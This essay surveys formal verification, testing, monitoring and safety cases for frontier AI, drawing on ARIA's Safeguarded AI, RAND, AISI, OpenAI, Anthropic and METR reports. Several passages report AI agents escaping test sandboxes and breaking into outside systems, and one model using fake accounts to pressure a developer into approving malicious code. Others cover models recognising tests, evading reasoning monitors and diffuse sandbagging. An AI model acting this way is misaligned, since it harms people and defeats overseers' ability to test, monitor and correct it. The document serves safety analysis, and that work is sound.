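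It may also be hard to keep such a system from becoming an agent. A user can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and ask again, and a short program can automate these steps. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that AI systems restricted to being tools are unstable for this reason and can't compete with agents. Omohundro replies that an AI system that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem for people. That may be true of problems people can state formally, but they can't state much of what they ask of AI today that way.

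### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most detailed critique of these proposals is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson first objects that proofs are about symbols, so they can only apply to a simplified description of the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

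Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that every guarantee is relative to a model. She replies that the model can be inexact as long as it allows for everything that can happen. The grid calculation did this by using ranges for demand and wind, so any schedule that is safe throughout those ranges is safe in reality.

The ranges are difficult to keep narrow enough. A model that allows any outcome is sound, but no plan would pass. If the grid's demand forecast could be wrong by 10 gigawatts instead of 1, the schedule would need a reserve of 12.7 gigawatts, more than 40 percent of demand. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible for AI safety. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, with three extra springs representing the soft rubber of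 the bat. The robot beats most people, so the simulation is useful, but the example does not settle the matter because, as Ammann says, the simulation has no proven limit on its error and so is not sound.

For machines that make DNA, the difficulty of a safety proof depends on what it must show. Dickson argues that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. Ammann proposes a much simpler test for viruses, which checks whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss dangerous sequences that do not belong to a virus. Hatfield-Dodds considers even such biological predictions far beyond current science. Omohundro avoids them by having a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences, so that the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing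 else. This is the most convincing of the replies, because it replaces a question about biology with one about access control, which formal methods handle well. The board could still make mistakes, and researchers would have to wait for its approval.

Dickson's objection therefore applies to bounded tasks too, but engineers can often deal with it by choosing a narrower property or accepting extra cost. The objection is far more serious for a general-purpose assistant that can write programs and message anyone, because its world model would have to include much of society. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if it can predict the world well, which would show that good world models are possible. But the system's predictions may be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can audit. A sound world model would also have to cover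 every possible plan, not just the one the system needs to succeed.

They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is an advantage because engineers can test written assumptions, as those at Intel did.

### Missing measurements

Even someone with a perfect set of laws could predict little without knowing the world's starting state. Dickson considers this a separate obstacle, because a full simulation of a person would need measurements of the brain and body that nobody can make. Google researchers have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

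Ammann again replies that the verifier can use ranges. If the specification only requires that a temperature stay below a limit, the verifier doesn't need the exact starting temperature. This works for a grid, whose operators already measure power and voltage at many points. They can cautiously estimate what they can't measure directly, such as the output of solar panels on private roofs.

However, the ranges have to be true. A sensor that is off by far more than its stated error could make a dangerous schedule look safe. A false sensor reading caused a similar failure on the Boeing 737 MAX, where it triggered MCAS. Comparing several sensors reduces this risk. For a chatbot, the missing measurements would include what its users already believe and what they intend to do with its answers, and it is hard to imagine a useful range for those.

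### Harms that resist specification

Dickson doubts that anyone could specify misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. The effect of a chatbot's answer also depends on who passes it on and to whom. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with harmful advice. Even a requirement that the AI system never give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure of harm may work until a capable system optimises for it and finds ways to score well while still doing damage.

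Here the defenders largely agree with their critics. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She recommends it for fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the specification can simply list the states the system must never enter.

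Even a system in a box could manipulate the people who talk to it. Another commenter asked Ammann how one would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A third commenter gave the only detailed answer, which was to assume that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than some number of bits, and to restrict how much the AI system may communicate. Nobody knows what that number is, and the restriction would make a general assistant useless, though it would do little harm to a grid scheduler.

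Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when explaining why it matters. The complaint is fair, although he adds that the two arguments often come from different people. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect power grids, water supplies and software, limiting the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. That would be valuable, but it would not guarantee the safety of the AI system itself.

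### How long a guarantee lasts

Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to hold only for short periods, if at all. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a calculation that shows why. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a grid's model has an ε of one in 10,000 for each half-hour. A one-day plan has 48 steps and is safe with a probability of at least 99.5 percent. For a one-year plan, which has 17,520 steps, the guaranteed minimum is only 17 percent. The value of ε has to come from experience with the model, because no proof can supply it.

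Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and switching it to a safe mode if it can't be reapproved. Ammann adds that with a Black-Box Simplex design, the verifier only has to check a step or two ahead, as long as the backup controller can still recover afterwards.

This works well for a grid if the specification includes the state at the end of the period. Otherwise a schedule could pass a one-day check by draining every battery and reservoir before midnight, leaving no safe schedule for the next day. A general-purpose agent may have no safe mode to return to, for instance after others have copied a program it released. People also adapt to AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to the cars, which would invalidate earlier safety figures.

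Dickson raises two more practical doubts. One is that AI will help with proofs, but won't help with models and specifications until it is already dangerously capable. The part about proofs has held up well. AI now writes very long proofs about ordinary code, and specifications have become the bottleneck. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models too, but she does not want to automate that work fully, because a misaligned AI system could then put a false assumption into the model.

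The other doubt is whether the system actually running is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. This objection matters most for international agreements, because governments that want to verify each other's AI systems need such protection, while a grid operator that installs its own gatekeeper can do without much of it.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

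The main attempt to test the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that started in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple originally led it, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists its budget as £59 million. Researchers were to develop a gatekeeper and use it for tasks such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. Successful demonstrations were meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

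ARIA had reserved £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning for this. It cancelled that funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon have most of the abilities that the money was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants.

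Ammann now leads the programme and, in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. These include a shared database in which many AI agents can work on models and proofs at once, and software that helps people find hidden assumptions in a specification. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

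It begins with cybersecurity. Teams working in eight-week cycles use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team tries to break it. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a proved firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet for connections that once had their own wires. Grid management and supply chains are still listed as later applications. For supply chains, ARIA reports that one team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models.

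This doesn't refute the original idea, because ARIA changed course before anyone had tried a complete gatekeeper on a real grid. Its reason for cancelling the machine-learning work supports one of the idea's assumptions, that AI would greatly reduce the work formal methods require. The turn to cybersecurity is harder to interpret. ARIA cites the urgency of the threat and the faster feedback that software allows. But software is also the field where the world model is easiest to write, as Dickson's objections would suggest, so success there will provide little evidence about physical systems.

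The thesis is more discouraging about politics. A gatekeeper on one grid protects that grid, but not against an AI system that somebody else runs without one. Protection against advanced AI in general would require nearly every developer of powerful systems to use gatekeepers, even for work that nobody knows how to specify. The revised programme also depends more on frontier models than the original plan did, and Ammann lists as an open question how far its success will depend on these models being aligned and reliable. A proof checker will catch the frontier models' faulty proofs, but people still have to find the false assumptions in their descriptions of the world.

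## Which mix of construction, testing and monitoring is feasible for frontier models?

Nobody can prove a frontier model safe, but a frontier system contains much more than its model. The weights run on chips and on serving software, which collects users' requests and returns the answers. When the model works as an agent, a sandbox limits what its commands can reach. People and other programs then act on its outputs. The evidence available today differs from part to part:

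| Part | Proof | Design | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and serving software | Yes, for circuits, kernels and libraries | Separate partitions, one-way links | Routine | Routine |
| Sandbox and permissions | Yes, for small kernels and exact rules | No internet access, few commands | Attempts to break out | Logs of commands and network traffic |
| Model weights | Only for tiny models or narrow properties | Data filtering and training on principles, without guarantees | The main source of evidence | Limited, through the model's internal signals |
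| Outputs | Yes, if the task has a formal specification | Restricted formats | Red-teaming | Learned classifiers |
| Use in the world | Perhaps in closed fields such as power grids | Gradual release, limited access | Trials with users | Incident reports, patterns across many users |

A feasible mix today therefore has proofs around the model, and tests and monitors for the model itself and most of what it writes.

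### Proof around the model

The software that serves a model has some precise requirements, such as that no user sees any part of another user's conversation. In March 2023 a fault in an open-source library, unrelated to the model, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to repair it. A proof that the software keeps users' data separate, like the one for the seL4 kernel, could have prevented such a leak.

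In June 2026 the US research organisation RAND published a survey that, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), asked 23 experts whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. A later RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), gives a positive answer for one kind of facility. It sets out a design for data centres that run finished models and protect them from hostile states. The design combines formal methods with strict partitions and data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND says engineers can build such centres today with proven technologies, and recommends them for national security and emergency response.

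A data diode that brings requests in can't carry the weights out. The answers still have to leave through another link, but its capacity limits how fast a thief could copy the model. Suppose the weights take up 500 gigabytes and the outgoing link carries one megabit a second. That is more than 100,000 characters of text a second, enough for many users, but copying the weights would take at least 46 days.

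All this protects the model from people, but it doesn't stop harmful answers, which pass through the link as easily as harmless ones.

### Sandboxes that leaked

In 2026 several developers found that their agents had reached systems outside the test environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the cases that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, a misconfiguration had left test environments connected to the internet.

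Formal methods are well suited to finding misconfigurations. "No machine in the test network can reach the internet" is an exact statement about a finite set of rules, so a tool can check it for every possible path. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-Based Networks* (2019), by John Backes and colleagues at Amazon, describes such a tool. A tool like this might have found Anthropic's mistake before the tests began, if someone had run it on the right network and described the settings completely.

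A third incident had a different cause, which was that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access in a cybersecurity test because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people. The sandbox allowed the connection, so a proof that it worked as specified would have succeeded. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of the tests.

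Getting permissions right mostly means giving an agent as few as possible. This is the first of ten principles for agents in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). An agent that sorts invoices, for example, needs to read one folder and write to another, but doesn't need a web browser or permission to delete anything. Designs like CaMeL, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules, can enforce such limits whatever the model writes.

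However, the software that enforces the limits has to withstand the model. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A sandbox that withstood last year's models may contain such flaws. This is a good reason to keep the enforcing software small and prove it correct, and to have the strongest available models attack it, as OpenAI now does with its own containment.

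### What ten thousand clean tests show

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it could still fail 300,000 times in a billion requests. To show a rate below one in a million, testers need three million tests without a failure. That is feasible if a program judges the answers, but very hard if experts have to.

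The limit also applies only if the tests resemble the model's actual work. Developers often test agents on short tasks, and users then give them long ones. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one step out of 10,000, and the steps are independent. It will fail on about 0.1 percent of tasks with ten steps, but on about 39 percent of tasks with 5,000 steps. Real steps aren't independent, so testers can't calculate the failure rate on long tasks from the rate on short ones, and they have to run long tasks as well.

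### Models that recognise tests

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better when tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this ability has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model detected it was being tested.

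If the model recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and behaves better in those than it otherwise would, only the other 1,000 provide evidence about real use. The limit from the 3/n rule then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the rule gives no limit. Testers usually don't know how many tests the model recognised, because it can recognise a test without writing that it does.

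In one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being in a test. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they behaved better because they were aware of the test, the results may show little about how they behave in real use.

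Testers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from recorded requests, but they can't be sure that they have succeeded, so some of the evidence has to come from use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes evaluations, monitoring after release and incident investigations in the company's risk assessment. Aviation also gains much of its confidence from aircraft in service, but it starts with a small fleet. A developer can copy this by releasing a model to a limited group first, although a popular model may still answer more requests in its first week than testers could examine in years.

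### Errors that pass every layer

Since no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers combine several. Suppose a model makes a harmful error once in 10,000 requests, and a monitor catches 99 percent of these errors. In a billion requests, the number that get through is

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1,000

The last factor has to be the share of the model's actual errors that the monitor misses. Developers usually measure it on examples they have collected or invented, which may be easier to catch. Suppose the model makes 100,000 errors. Half are obvious, and the monitor catches 99 percent of them. The other half are subtle errors that the monitor also tends to make, and it catches 1 percent of them. The monitor then misses 50,000 errors, half of the total.

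The best-known evidence for this kind of overlap comes from ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave students at two universities the same requirements for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and they then ran every version on a million random inputs.

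Most of the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than one input in 100. But at least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply only about 130 such inputs.

This factor of ten applies only to those programs, and the overlap between AI models could be smaller or larger. A larger overlap is a concern because developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another, and both may have learned from much the same text, whereas the students had different teachers.

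Adding a second monitor of the same type doesn't help much. If each monitor catches 99 percent of the obvious errors and 1 percent of the subtle ones, the second reduces the number that get through only from 50,000 to about 49,000. If the two monitors missed errors independently, the number would fall to 25,000. A strict set of permissions may do more. If 60 percent of the 50,000 errors involve an action that the agent has no permission to take, the permissions block those 30,000, even if the model and the monitor both missed them, and only 20,000 remain. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, and a rule about file access works very differently from a neural network.

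Measuring the overlap takes a lot of work. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 percent of real errors, a developer needs a sample of about 300 real errors, and the monitor must have caught every one. If one request in 10,000 produces an error, the developer has to check about three million requests to collect that sample, and has to find the errors without relying on the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

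A monitor's performance also changes when the model changes. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in frontier models.

Monitoring also requires extra computation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the increase at about 20 percent during development at OpenAI. That is a large amount for a frontier developer, although a gatekeeper or a proved sandbox would also take resources, mostly experts' time.

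### How a safety case joins the layers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones.

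Suppose a company wants to claim that a coding agent is acceptably safe for its own staff to use for three months. The case might rest on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the internet | Automatic check of the network rules, failed attempts to break out | A connection missing from the description of the network |
| It attempts something harmful in at most 3 of 10,000 tasks | 10,000 clean tests | The agent recognises the tests |
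| The monitor catches at least 99 percent of these attempts | 300 real attempts, all caught | New attempts differ from the old ones |
| Staff can undo the rest | Backups, practice in restoring them | The agent can also change the backups |

Writing the claims side by side makes gaps easier to see. For example, the second and third claims might both fail if the agent learns to recognise when somebody is watching it. A good case would include this possibility and rely more on the other two claims.

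Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

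AI makes a safety case even harder to build. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. If a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier may change it, leaving the company with evidence about a model it no longer uses. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so the claim becomes that the system is no worse than what it replaces. This standard can be reasonable, but only if somebody has measured how safe the old arrangement was.

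### OpenAI's safety cases and halt system

Traditional safety cases justify putting a system into service, but AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI risks now arise earlier, during development. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

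OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of safeguards for three stages. During research, frontier models train without live internet access. When its own staff start to use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

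OpenAI can also halt its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too, much as a train's air brakes engage when the pipe loses pressure. This is sound engineering, because a fault in the halt system causes a delay rather than a loss of control.

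However, the 35 seconds begin only with the decision to stop the agent. Suppose a monitor needs one minute to raise an alarm, and a member of staff needs five minutes to understand it. An agent that issues a command every five seconds will have issued 79 commands by the time it stops. This response may be fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but it is too slow to prevent an action that nobody can undo, such as publishing a stolen password, so such actions have to wait for approval before they run.

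### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

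Nobody can multiply phrases like these the way one multiplies the rates for a model and its monitor. The claims are also not independent. Anthropic says one limit of its analysis is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, the alignment tests are less convincing, and tests for covert capabilities probably are too.

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not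 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. A critical verdict published under these terms deserves some trust. METR had already looked more widely in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

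"The model isn't capable enough" is a valid argument in a safety case while it is true, but it is the only argument in the case that weakens as the developer makes models more capable. There are signs that it is becoming harder to make. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. OpenAI's Astra has crossed a threshold for cybersecurity. Once the argument from limited capability fails, the safety case depends entirely on the other layers, and METR did not find them strong enough for that.

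### More proof, better testing or more layers

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about where the effort should go. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts about research priorities. They say that uncertainty over which technical directions to pursue is holding back progress.

Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026), in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, want the United States to make mathematical verification a national mission. *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), from a workshop at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), suggests a narrower use of formal methods, to put guaranteed boundaries around AI systems whose own behaviour nobody can predict exactly. The case for more proof has become much stronger since language models began to write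 proofs. Mike Dodds's *Specifications Don't Exist*, written for the formal methods company Galois, gives the main counterargument in its title.

Jake Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, puts testing first in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He argues that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them, and calls for public, standardised testing tools with formal checks built in. Standard tests would let outsiders compare models and make it harder for developers to choose tests on which their own models do well. But models can recognise a public test more easily, and developers may train for it, deliberately or not, so some of the tests would have to stay secret.

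The *Singapore Consensus* favours defence in depth, in which each layer catches some of what the others miss. It now counts society's resilience as one of those layers, because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so part of the problem is that companies don't use them. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, argues for continuous monitoring and updating with a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. Limits of this type apply to methods meant to work in every case, and they still allow proofs about particular systems. For example, no tool can decide whether every program is correct, but engineers have proved some kernels and compilers correct.

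These views conflict less than their advocates suggest, because they suit different parts of the system. A developer can use both a proved sandbox and a good set of evaluations. The main disagreement is about how a catastrophe would happen. If a model could cause one only by escaping, stealing its own weights or seizing control of other computers, it would have to cross a boundary that engineers can describe exactly, and more proof would be the best use of further effort. Layers of permissions and monitors would also help.

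Harm could also come through the system's intended outputs. Anthropic's risk report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. A model could do this to safety research without leaving its sandbox or breaking a rule about files. Each flaw might look like an honest mistake, so a monitor would have little to detect, and a proof checker could help only with formally stated results. Researchers would have to compare the model's work with what it is capable of, which again requires tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests.
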